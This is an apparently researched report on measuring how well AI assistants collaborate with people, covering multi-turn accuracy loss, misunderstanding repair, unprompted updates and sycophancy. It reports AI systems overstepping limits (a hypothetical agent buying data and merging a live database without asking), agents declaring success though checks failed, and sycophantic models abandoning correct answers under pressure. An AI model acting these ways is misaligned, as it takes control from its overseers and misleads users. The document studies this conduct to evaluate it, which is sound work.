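Newer models still have the problem, though it is smaller in some tasks. Laban and colleagues originally reported an average drop of 39 percent (presumably averaged differently, since 25 points out of 90 is 28 percent). The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank to 33 percent in a retest, and that some models lost only 10 to 20 percent in Python programming. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers one after another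 instead of all at once. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o. Across models, however, correct refusals to answer were harder to maintain than correct answers.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7 percent when one message contained the whole task and 55.4 percent when the user spread it over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 96 to 93 percent in programming, but from 94 to 43 percent in database queries. A company that tested its assistant only on programming could therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy.

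Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a breakdown in the interaction rather than to the model's ability. They reduced the loss by adding a component that rewrites a user's vague messages as explicit instructions. According to The Decoder, Laban and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy for a conversation that goes wrong, in which the user asks for a summary of all the requests and starts a new conversation with it. Unless the user corrects the summary first, any misunderstanding in it will carry over to the new conversation.

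### PARLEY: four puzzles and six kinds of failure

In *PARLEY*, published in November 2026, Hernandez and Wilson of Microsoft Research studied how pairs of AI agents fail when each has something the other lacks. Every pair consisted of two copies of GPT-4o, a model well behind those of late 2026, and no people took part.

The researchers ran 100 conversations for each of four puzzles. Each conversation ended when the agents solved the puzzle or reached 30 turns. They then ran another 50 per puzzle with added instructions on how to avoid and repair failures.

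| Puzzle | What the agents have to do | Solved without the instructions | Solved with them | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | One sees four abstract shapes in order and describes them, and the other selects them | 34% | 46% | 0.16 |
| Grid Coordination | They copy a pattern, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% | 0.42 |
| Scene Comparison | Each sees a scene with two objects missing, and they identify all four | 80% | 88% | 0.26 |
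| Map Task | One sees a map and guides the other, who can move but not see it | 55% | 68% | 0.16 |
| All four | | 60.5% | 70.5% | 0.019 |

To find out what went wrong, Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in the first 400 conversations, including successful ones. An algorithm grouped the 1,621 errors into six patterns by similarity.

| Pattern | Typical error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
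| Visual interpretation | An agent misreads a symbol on the screen | 5.6% |
| Spatial reasoning | An agent directs its partner into a visible obstacle | 6.0% |
| Progress tracking | The agents lose track of what they have tried | 15.1% |
| Feedback integration | An agent learns that an answer is wrong and later submits it again | 21.2% |
| Verification | The agents declare success although a check found a mistake | 34.7% |
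| Grounding | An agent describes something too vaguely or at needless length | 17.4% |

Failure to integrate feedback was the strongest sign that a pair would fail. It appeared in 78.5 percent of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5 percent of the successful ones. Part of that gap may come from length, because unsuccessful conversations ran for all 30 turns while successful ones averaged about 11, which gave the unsuccessful pairs more chances to repeat a mistake. The AI that listed the errors could also see how each conversation went, which may have influenced what it listed.

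The agents' six added instructions were to treat first impressions as hypotheses, express doubt when evidence was weak, change one thing at a time, state what each piece of feedback meant, change strategy after two failures, and use precise descriptions. Scores improved on all four puzzles, but only the overall improvement was statistically significant. Since the comparison group got no extra instructions, we can't tell which of the six helped, or whether a general reminder to be careful would have worked as well.

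PARLEY mainly gives the heat pump company things to look for. For example, if an assistant is told "these are last year's sales" and submits the same figures again, it has failed to integrate feedback, whatever it says in reply. It is unclear whether the instructions would help a newer assistant working with a person.

### Repairs per misunderstanding

More repairs can mean that a pair has more trouble or takes more care. Fewer repairs can mean that the partners understand each other, that nobody noticed a mistake, or that the person gave up, as some human matchers did. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's repair depended on whom they believed they were addressing, so the same count may mean different things in a human team and in a human-assistant pair.

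PARLEY contains a similarly surprising result. Verification errors appeared in 89 percent of successful conversations but only 70 percent of unsuccessful ones. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs checked more often and so had more chances to make these errors. When they controlled for the puzzle being solved and the other five patterns, verification errors were associated with failure, the opposite of what the raw counts suggest.

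The company can avoid some of this by counting misunderstandings as well as repairs:

repair rate = misunderstandings repaired / misunderstandings that occurred

The evaluator has to plant ambiguous phrases to get the second number, much like the gaps in the briefs. For example, "units" could mean complete heating systems or only the outdoor part. The analyst's briefing gives the intended meaning, while the assistant's files make the other meaning look plausible. If the assistant asks which is meant before starting, no misunderstanding occurs, and the evaluator counts the question separately. If the assistant chooses the wrong meaning, the evaluator checks whether the pair later corrects the mistake.

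Suppose two assistants each face the same 24 ambiguous phrases, with these invented results:

| Assistant | Misunderstandings | Repaired | Repair rate | Left in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 60% | 8 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 75% | 2 |

A has twice as many repairs as B, but B has the higher repair rate and leaves fewer mistakes in the report. A measure that treats repairs as a sign of trouble would rank B above A here, but it would rank an assistant that misread all 24 phrases and repaired none above both.

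The difference between 60 and 75 percent could easily be due to chance with so few cases (p = 0.67 on Fisher's exact test). The two assistants also misread different phrases, and B's eight may have been the hardest to notice. The company should therefore compare the rates on phrases that both misread, and also give the number of mistakes left in the final report. The difference in mistakes left, 8 versus 2 out of 24, is stronger evidence (p = 0.07), although both tests treat misunderstandings in the same conversation as independent.

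### Delay, who starts the repair, and whether the fix lasts

A repair rate doesn't distinguish a correction made after one sentence from one made after three chapters. The table describes four invented misunderstandings in more detail.

| Misunderstood phrase | Who signaled the problem | Work to redo | Correct in the next draft | Correct in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The spring figures" | Analyst | One chapter | Yes | Yes |
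| "Units" | Assistant, when two totals didn't match | One table | Yes | Yes |
| "Northern Poland" | Analyst | Two paragraphs | No, although the assistant apologized | No |
| "The price", meaning before tax | Analyst | The sales forecast | Yes | No, the summary has the old price |

The repair rate is 100 percent if the evaluator counts apologies, 75 percent if they count corrected drafts, and 50 percent if they count correct final reports. The final report is the best basis for the main score because it is what management reads. The other two columns help the evaluator find where the repair failed.

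Delay can be counted in turns, but a single turn may cover a minute or five hours of work, so the amount of work to redo is usually more informative. Late repair might also be less likely to succeed. In PARLEY, pairs still working at turn 12 had a 37 percent chance of solving the puzzle, and those still working at turn 20 had a 19 percent chance. But hard puzzles also take longer, so these figures don't show that delay caused the failures. The company could test whether delay makes repair less likely to succeed by having analysts point out the same planted misunderstanding in either the first or the third draft, chosen at random.

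The evaluator can measure how much of the work of repair falls to the analyst by calculating the share of repairs that the analyst started, which is three out of four in the table. A high share counts against the assistant only if it could have noticed the problems itself. It had evidence of the misunderstanding about "units" because two totals disagreed, but perhaps nothing in its files suggested that the price was before tax. The evaluator should also count misunderstandings that nobody noticed, since otherwise the analyst's share could be low because the analyst missed most of the assistant's mistakes.

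A fix can be lost because the old version remains in the conversation. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes a test with repeated price changes in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price the user had already replaced, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent. Chen and colleagues studied tasks that models solved in an ordinary conversation but failed after the user changed a requirement. The old requirement reappeared in 31 percent of failed answers. When the user considered a change but rejected it, the rejected version appeared in 60 percent of failed answers. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found that even GPT-5.5 became less accurate on math problems with each change.

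The company should therefore check a correction again several turns later, after the assistant has worked on something else, and search the whole report for the old figure. It should also include a few wrong objections. If the analyst mistakenly insists that the transport contract ends in July, a good assistant cites the signed contract and keeps August. An assistant that accepts the change has added an error, so the evaluator should count it as a failure.

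## Measuring timing, unprompted updates and silence

As with the spring figures, a wrong choice by the assistant is easier to correct when the analyst hears about it early. An evaluator therefore needs to record when each side passes on information and to interpret silence, which can mean that all is well or that a problem has gone unnoticed.

### Why good crews can be quiet

Members of a practised crew often give each other information before anyone asks for it. A first officer who knows that the captain will soon want the weather at the destination looks it up and reads it out. Researchers call this implicit coordination, which means anticipating what others need and providing it unasked. In explicit coordination, people send information or act because someone requested it. Anticipation saves a message, which helps most when everyone is busy. A guest on the podcast MindWorks described good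 teams that talked less than poor ones because their members knew each other's roles and mentioned only the important parts of a situation.

This depends on shared expectations about the task and about who does what, which psychologists call team cognition. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies and found that teams with stronger team cognition tend to perform better. In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler (2021) reports an average correlation of 0.35, equivalent to about 12 percent of the variation in performance. The average ranges from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the kind of team.

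Teams don't need a long history together to adapt well. In the *Team coordination dynamics* experiment, some people returned for a second session with the same team and others with a new one. When the researchers introduced unexpected changes to the task, the newly mixed teams adapted better.

### The anticipation ratio

Crew researchers measure implicit coordination with the anticipation ratio:

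anticipation ratio = information sent / information requested

In an example from *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995), people send 3.3 messages and make 2.1 requests a minute, so the ratio of information sent to information requested is 1.57. Researchers usually take a ratio above 1 as a sign of anticipation. If answers count as information sent, a crew that only answers questions scores exactly 1.

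Studies don't all use the same formula. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu et al., 2016) describes the ratio as all messages divided by requests. That would turn 1.57 into (3.3 + 2.1) / 2.1, or 2.57, and the dividing line would be 2 instead of 1. An evaluator should check which formula each study used before comparing ratios.

Researchers studying implicit coordination usually cite a 1999 article by Entin and Serfaty. According to Butchibabu and colleagues, it found that more implicit coordination was associated with fewer errors under heavy workload. Two theses from the US Naval Postgraduate School describe what appears to be the same experiment. Sixty people, nearly all military officers, formed 12 teams of five in a simulated warship command center. Each team had to identify aircraft and ships in the Arabian Gulf and decide which were threats.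 The teams played one calm and one stressful scenario, each lasting about half an hour, then received their training and played two more.

*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) compares three groups of four teams. The first group got no coordination training, the second learned to recognize stress and anticipate teammates' needs, and the third learned the same but also had leaders brief their teams periodically. Training improved observers' ratings of performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008), though these p-values are probably too low because the analysis treats two scenarios from the same team as independent. Teams with briefings improved as much in stressful scenarios as in calm ones, while the other trained teams improved less under stress. However, the teams with briefings were already strong before the training.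 Sperry summarizes an earlier experiment in the same series, in which updates from the leader reduced the need for requests but increased errors.

Sperry compared the four best teams with the three weakest. The table shows messages per minute. The figures for requests are the sum of separate figures for leaders and subordinates.

| | Four best teams | Three weakest teams |
|---|---|---|
| Information and instructions sent | 3.63 | 3.06 |
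| Requests | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| Acknowledgments | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| All messages | 7.67 | 6.25 |
| Anticipation ratio | 1.97 | 1.65 |

The best teams had the higher ratio, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.099). They also talked more, so these data don't support the idea that good crews are quiet. The observers who rated performance listened to the teams through headphones, so lively, orderly talk may have raised their ratings.

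The anticipation ratio ranked the best teams below the weakest when Sperry applied it to the information leaders exchanged. The information leaders sent, divided by the information they requested, was 0.84 in the best teams and 2.36 in the weakest. Leaders in both groups sent the same amount, but those of the best teams asked for information more than twice as often. Sperry suggests that they knew better what to ask. Every request lowers the ratio, including a good question that nobody could have anticipated.

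The theory also predicts that teams anticipate more under stress, but the ratio fell from 2.09 in the first part of the stressful scenarios to 1.45 in the last. In the calm scenarios, it rose from 1.67 to 2.29.

Butchibabu and colleagues looked more closely at the messages people send unasked. Thirteen teams of four collected colored blocks from rooms in a computer game. Teammates couldn't see or talk to each other, and sent ready-made messages from a menu. The five fastest teams had higher anticipation ratios than the five slowest in the medium and hard tasks. The researchers then separated messages about the next goal ("Room A2 contains a yellow block", when yellow comes next) from status updates ("I am in Room A1"). In the hard task, where the blocks had to arrive in an irregular order of colors, the fastest teams sent more messages about the next goal than the slowest (p = 0.039). In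 the easy task, the slowest teams sent more status updates.

The result for the hard task is weaker than the article's summary implies, because the researchers had set a stricter significance threshold of 0.017 to allow for multiple tests. But they cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which simulated agents that shared their intentions did better than those that shared what they currently saw.

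### When silence is a warning

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. US accident investigators concluded that the captain had failed to respond to the crew's remarks about fuel, and that the other two crew members either hadn't fully understood how critical the shortage was or hadn't managed to communicate their concern. A deferential junior member can mention a problem without insisting on it. If researchers scored teams by counting unprompted updates, those remarks would raise the crew's score.

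Updates can also be wrong. Sperry recounts how, in 1988, an officer on the USS Vincennes did not confirm reports that an approaching aircraft was descending before passing them on. The officer's own console would have shown that it was climbing. The ship shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian passenger plane.

People may also say nothing because they have lost track of what is happening and can't know which updates their teammates need. *Awareness and C2 Organizational Structure* cites a review of 18 Apache attack helicopter accidents over eight months. In nine of them, one or both crew members may have lost awareness of the situation.

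Overload is harder to judge from how much a team communicates. In the navy simulator, teams sent more messages in the stressful scenarios than in the calm ones (8.0 a minute compared with 6.1). *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* (Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues, 1998) found that how much management teams communicated predicted both how well they coordinated and how overloaded they were, but only coordination predicted their success. The number of messages alone therefore doesn't show whether a team is performing well.

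### Crews with an AI member

*The Impact of Communication Timing and Sequencing on Team Performance* (2024) compared all-human teams with human-AI teams that operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Message timing may differ between the two kinds of team, but message order predicted performance. Order can matter because some information is useful only before a certain step. A pilot who learns the right altitude for a photograph after passing the target has to fly back, however quickly the message came. In the market report, the assistant needs to settle what "the market" means before it calculates the forecast. Human response times are therefore a poor standard for an assistant, but the order of steps is worth checking.

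*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* compared 10 all-human and 12 mixed human-AI teams of three as they steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. The rules allowed free speech, only set command words, or no talking. The mixed teams talked less and did worse, but their silence is unlikely to be the main cause, because they also did worse when nobody was allowed to talk (p = 0.002). Neither kind of team did clearly better when it could speak.

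The "AI" was a hidden human expert, so the experiment shows how people react to a partner they believe is an AI. People working with the supposed AI moved their own controls more often than people in all-human teams, although it acted about as often as a person in the same role. They also talked less as the task got harder, while all-human teams talked slightly more. The researchers tested the two kinds of team in separate phases, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

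In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people each prepare burgers in a video game kitchen with a real language-model agent, built on GPT-4o mini. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four communication rules. Everyone played three games with a version of the agent that tried to infer the player's intentions and three with a version that didn't. The table gives the average of people's best scores.

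| Who could send messages | People | Agent that doesn't infer intentions | Agent that infers intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Scores were lowest with two-way communication and highest with no communication. The gap is about 15 points, which is what a team earned for one lettuce burger. The groups were small and individual scores varied a lot, so the order of the two middle rows means little.

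The result is better evidence of how much effort messaging took than of how useful dialogue is. To write to the agent, players had to click a button while orders were running out, and most sent less than one message per game. They said that writing added to their workload and that they found it hard to pay attention to the agent's messages. Their silence came from overload, but it did no visible harm because each player could see what the agent was carrying and where it was going. Still, some players who could read the agent's messages said that these helped them avoid duplicate work.

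An analyst can't see what an assistant is doing while it searches trade statistics in the background. In the kitchen, seeing what the partner was doing replaced messages, so the finding that pairs do better without messages doesn't transfer to the market report.

### What to record when an assistant works for hours

The anticipation ratio doesn't transfer well either. An assistant can write updates with almost no effort, so it could raise its ratio by posting one every ten minutes, which would disrupt the analyst's work. The many notifications that Qadri and colleagues' interviewees described in 2026 would have produced a very high ratio. Extra messages also take up time in human groups, as in Almaatouq and colleagues' puzzles.

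An assistant that stays silent can do more damage, as when the agents in AM-Bench broke rules missing from their instructions. Counting turns can't distinguish that silence from that of an assistant with no reason to speak.

The idea behind the ratio is more promising than the ratio itself. People work better with a partner who tells them what they need before they need it, and the block-collecting teams suggest that this is more often the next step than the current status. Whether the same holds for someone who checks on an assistant twice a day is still a hypothesis, since the crews worked together without a break and for no more than about half an hour at a time. To test it, the heat pump company could record four things:

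- Reporting delay: the time between the assistant finding something the analyst needs to know, according to its log, and telling the analyst.
- Decisions raised in time: the share of costly or irreversible steps for which the assistant asked first and waited for the answer.
- Catch-up time: how long the analyst takes to understand the state of the work after being away.
- Unnecessary interruptions: messages during the work that gave the analyst nothing to decide, correct or plan around.

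The evaluator should list the costly and irreversible steps before the work begins, because a step that turned out well is easy to overlook afterwards. If the analyst is in a meeting until four, an assistant that writes "I'll email the dealers at three unless you object" hasn't asked. A question about a step the brief already authorizes is an unnecessary interruption.

Measuring catch-up time requires a test of understanding, because otherwise an analyst who skims the summary will seem to catch up fastest. The evaluator can prepare a few questions, such as what the assistant has finished, which assumptions it made and what is still unresolved, and stop timing when the analyst can answer them correctly. Timing a colleague who has never seen the task is also useful, because they may have to take over when the analyst is ill or on holiday.

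### Two agents, one working day

Suppose the company gives the same job to two agents at nine in the morning. Each has to clean up the list of Polish dealers, calculate prices for 60 products and email the price list to 140 dealers by five. Three steps are costly or hard to undo: buying market data for €4,000, merging duplicate records in the live customer database, and sending the emails. The brief doesn't authorize any of them. At 10:20, both agents discover that some competitors' prices include tax and others don't, and both wrongly assume that the company's own list should include it.

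Agent A posts a status update every hour from ten to four, and asks before it sends the emails. It buys the data and merges the records without asking. Agent B posts no status updates. It asks before each of the three steps, and once asks for a logo that is already in its files. The invented results are as follows:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages during the work | 8 | 4 |
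| Unnecessary interruptions | 6 | 1 |
| Costly or irreversible steps raised in time | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Delay in reporting the tax assumption | 100 minutes | 280 minutes |
| Time the agent spent waiting for answers | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Analyst's time on messages during the day | 24 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Analyst's catch-up time at five | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Anticipation ratio | 5.0 | 1.5 |

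The analyst asked each agent for information twice, so both ratios in the last row have a denominator of 2. Agent A sent seven updates, two answers and a final report, so its ratio is 10 / 2. Agent B sent two answers and a final report, so its ratio is 3 / 2. Messages that ask for a decision count as requests by the agent, so these totals exclude them. On this measure, A looks more than three times as good as B.

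However, A took up 59 minutes of the analyst's time in all, compared with 30 for B. Most of the difference comes from the end of the day, when the analyst had to work out from seven updates and a log what A had decided. The company already had a license for the data, and the merge combined six dealers that had separate branches, which took a colleague three hours to undo. Two questions, at about five minutes each, would have prevented both mistakes. Even if both steps had gone well, A would deserve the same score for raising decisions, because nobody had a chance to stop it.

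Agent B was worse than A in one respect, because it took longer to mention its assumption about tax. A happened to mention the tax in its noon update, so the analyst corrected the assumption after 100 minutes. B mentioned it only at three, when it asked for permission to send the price list, and then had to recalculate all 60 prices. For most of the day, B's silence had made it look competent. A better agent would behave like B but send one more message at 10:25: "I'm including tax in all prices, which affects the whole list."

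The other drawback of B's approach is the 75-minute wait. It did no harm here because the job still finished by five, but it might on a tighter schedule. An evaluator who applies the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking should therefore count the agent's idle time as well as the interruption. An agent can reduce its idle time by asking about the merge at ten and working on the prices until the answer comes.

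On a job with no costly or irreversible steps, such as summarizing 50 articles, A's main fault would be its pointless updates. The company shouldn't combine the measures into one score for all jobs, since how much each one matters depends on what can go wrong in the job.

To judge the silent stretches in a real job, an evaluator has to read the log and check whether, during each stretch, the agent came across anything that would have changed the analyst's instructions. If it didn't, it was right to stay silent. The company can make this easier by planting such a discovery, like the tax problem, and running the job on a copy of the database with an email system that doesn't deliver messages.

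The evaluator also needs to check what the analyst's silence means. If B reports its assumption at 10:25 and gets no reply, the analyst may have agreed, may have been too busy to read the message, or may have assumed that the agent knew best. The evaluator can ask the analyst at the end of the day which of the agent's assumptions they noticed, and shouldn't count any they never saw as approved.

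## Measuring rapport, trust and satisfaction

An analyst who notices a doubtful assumption may say nothing because objecting can feel awkward or reveal ignorance. Researchers who study human teams attribute this reluctance to a lack of psychological safety. Psychological safety is team members' shared belief that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or proposing an untested idea.

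### What researchers found in human teams

According to Utah Valley University's *The Hidden Advantage of High-Performing Teams*, the best hospital units that Amy Edmondson of Harvard studied reported more errors than the others and fixed problems faster because staff spoke up early. A nurse who expects blame for a wrong dose keeps quiet, and colleagues can't correct what they don't know about. A low number of reported errors can therefore mean that people are hiding them.

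Edmondson's 1999 questionnaire measures psychological safety by asking members how far they agree with seven statements, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". Frazier and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 people. LeaderFactor's *The 10 Outcomes of Psychological Safety* gives their corrected correlation between safety and task performance as 0.43, equivalent to about 18 percent of the variation in performance. Success may also make a team feel safe, so the correlation doesn't show how much safety improves the work. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026) reviewed 112 studies, and 23 of them link safety to more open communication, which gives some support to the idea that safety improves work by helping people speak openly.

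*Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (2024) compared five established measures. Edmondson's questionnaire was used in more than half of the studies but got the lowest rating for rigor, according to Psych Safety's *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*.

Cohesion, team members' sense of belonging together, is a related idea. People who feel part of a group have more reason to help each other and to stay when the work gets difficult. Cohesion is more strongly associated with open conversation than with the sharing of unique facts, so a cohesive team can still miss a decisive fact. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) summarizes research that uses pronouns such as "we" as a sign of cohesion.

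Researchers also measure how similar partners' language styles are. A common method compares how often two people use each kind of function word, such as pronouns or prepositions, and averages the results:

style matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the percentages of each person's words that belong to one category. If pronouns make up 12 percent of one person's words and 8 percent of the other's, the score is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. Between people, a high score may mean that they are paying attention to each other or want to get along.

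### Which half of the mechanism remains

An assistant has no social standing to lose, so asking whether it "feels safe" is pointless. The risk with an assistant is that it agrees too readily.

The analyst's half still partly applies. The analyst doesn't have to fear an assistant's contempt, which may make it easier to ask what a basic term means. But people are often polite to computers, and some may hesitate to reject a draft for the third time. The analyst may also worry about other people, because if managers can read the chat, asking a basic question there is as revealing as asking it in a meeting.

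Several of Edmondson's statements make little sense for such a pair, including one about whether members reject others for being different. An evaluator could ask instead whether the analyst held back any questions or doubts, and why.

Style matching is even less useful. An assistant can imitate the analyst's style without understanding the request, just as a voice system can copy pitch. A high score might even correlate with too much agreement.

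### People paired with people or with AI agents

Friendly talk may matter less with an AI assistant than between colleagues if the assistant needs no reassurance. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, provide the most direct comparison of human and AI partners. In October 2024 they randomly assigned people to work with another person or with an agent built on GPT-4o. The final sample had 976 people with human partners and 1,258 with AI partners. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but couldn't submit ads. Participants were told what their partner was only afterwards, although 94.5 percent of those with an AI had guessed correctly.

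People with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages than people with a human partner. A language model sorted the messages into categories. The share of messages about the task's content or process was 9 percentage points higher with an AI partner, a relative increase of 24 percent. The share of social and emotional messages was 11 percentage points lower, a relative decrease of 19 percent.

People working with an AI also produced 50 percent more ads each than people in human teams. But human teams had two people, so one person with an AI made only about three quarters as many ads as a human team. Raters preferred the text of the human-AI ads and the images of the human teams' ads. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million impressions, the two kinds of ad performed about equally well.

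Ju and Aral then examined whether each communication style was associated with better results. The table shows their estimates, converted to the change in results associated with a 10-percentage-point higher share of one kind of message.

| Higher share of | Result | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task messages | Ads per person | −0.42 | +0.05 |
| Task messages | Text rating (1 to 7) | −0.04 | +0.03 |
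| Task messages | Image rating (1 to 7) | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Social and emotional messages | Ads per person | +0.43 | −0.06 |

Pairs of people who talked more about personal matters and feelings were more productive, but human-AI pairs showed no such advantage. Ju and Aral conclude that task-oriented communication made human-AI teams more productive, but the estimated gain is tiny. Teams that sent only task messages would produce just half an ad more than teams that sent none.

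The study randomly assigned the partner but not the style, so these results are correlations. The emotional category also includes attitudes toward the task, so a complaint about a bad image would count as an "interpersonal" message. In that case, the bad image would have caused the message, not the reverse. The results are a good reason not to reward small talk with an assistant, but they don't show that telling people to be more businesslike would help.

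### Agreeable assistants and good ratings

Companies often ask users how satisfied they are, which is cheap and seems to measure what matters. But people also like agreement, so an assistant can earn higher ratings by agreeing with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when criticism would be more useful.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. On posts where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. Compared with people whose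 AI criticized them, those whose AI endorsed them felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the replies about 9 percent higher and were more inclined to use the AI again.

The experiment had no neutral AI for comparison, and nobody could check whose account of these conflicts was correct. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) instead used a task with known errors. In the study, 24 students with little experience of machine learning tried to improve two faulty programs, one with each of two chatbots. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, relying on unhelpful advice in about 47 percent of their interactions with it, compared with 3 percent for the other. Yet they rated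 both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent noticed no difference.

Bo and colleagues had a separate model compare the students' beliefs with the solutions and pass any misconceptions to both chatbots. An ordinary assistant often doesn't know that the user is wrong, so the gap between two ordinary assistants would probably be smaller. But the ratings didn't reflect even the large gap in this study.

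*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The objective version was told to put accuracy first, the baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. Each version answered ordinary knowledge questions, as well as questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about topics such as a four-day working week.

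| Version | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | | |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The last two columns show differences on five-point scales. People found the most steadfast version the least respectful and least satisfying, but making the model more agreeable brought no clear gain over the baseline, which already agreed with users often. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ between versions.

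The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, and the discussion topics had no correct answer, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. People may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement, but Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both together, so their study can't separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues varied them independently in another experiment and found that a warm, human-like tone made little difference to people's ratings or judgments, so a friendlier tone may not be enough to make people like disagreement.

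### Why satisfaction is still worth measuring

An accurate assistant doesn't help people who avoid using it. In the ChatBench data that Kong and colleagues reanalyzed, people lost more accuracy by trusting GPT-4o too little than by trusting it too much. Someone who finds an assistant exhausting may also accept another wrong draft just to end the conversation. Low satisfaction can reveal these problems, which testing the assistant alone would miss.

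People's opinion of an assistant also seems to affect how they use it. In Ju and Aral's experiment, the agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points around the time a person praised its work. Praise between people had no clear effect of this kind. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or used no AI. People with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The difference from the neutral group was modest (0.37 points on a seven-point scale), and feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for over half of it.

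Satisfaction ratings help predict whether people will use an assistant again, but they don't show whether people should. Trust ratings similarly don't show whether that trust is warranted. An analyst who accepts 95 percent of an assistant's correct figures and 90 percent of its wrong ones trusts it a great deal but barely distinguishes between the two. An analyst who accepts 90 percent of the correct figures and 30 percent of the wrong ones might give a lower trust rating but would produce a much better report. Evaluators should record both acceptance rates alongside the trust rating.

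### How an AI affects the people around it

An assistant can change how the people who work with it treat each other. In the first of two experiments, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova had 97 people answer customer complaints with a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to be either empathic or formal. Each person then discussed the task with an interviewer. On average, 3.00 words in each of their utterances matched words from the version they had worked with, and 2.79 matched words from the other version. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one word in every five utterances.

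In the second experiment, 20 teams solved a puzzle by video call while a voice assistant played recorded hints. The hints were either helpful or useless, and the voice sounded either human or robotic. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned and adopted some of its terms, although most participants didn't consider it a team member. Judging by their pronouns, teams with a useless robotic assistant were the most cohesive, while those with a useless human-sounding one rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that people united against the robotic voice but found the human-sounding one harder to exclude.

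That explanation is speculative, since each combination had only five teams. Every team had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether having one raises or lowers cohesion. It does show why cohesion is a poor measure of an assistant's quality. Team members may grow closer because a useless assistant annoys them.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied how an AI's personality affects psychological safety. The researchers placed 905 people in three-member chat groups, some of which secretly included one or two AI members. The AI members were either supportive or contrarian (questioning assumptions and disagreeing). Participants correctly identified only 31 percent of them.

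In the creative task, which was to invent a film plot, people grouped with one contrarian AI reported psychological safety 0.67 standard deviations lower than people in all-human groups. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations for people whose only partners were two contrarian AIs. Independent raters also rated the creative discussions lower when a contrarian AI took part and higher when a supportive one did.

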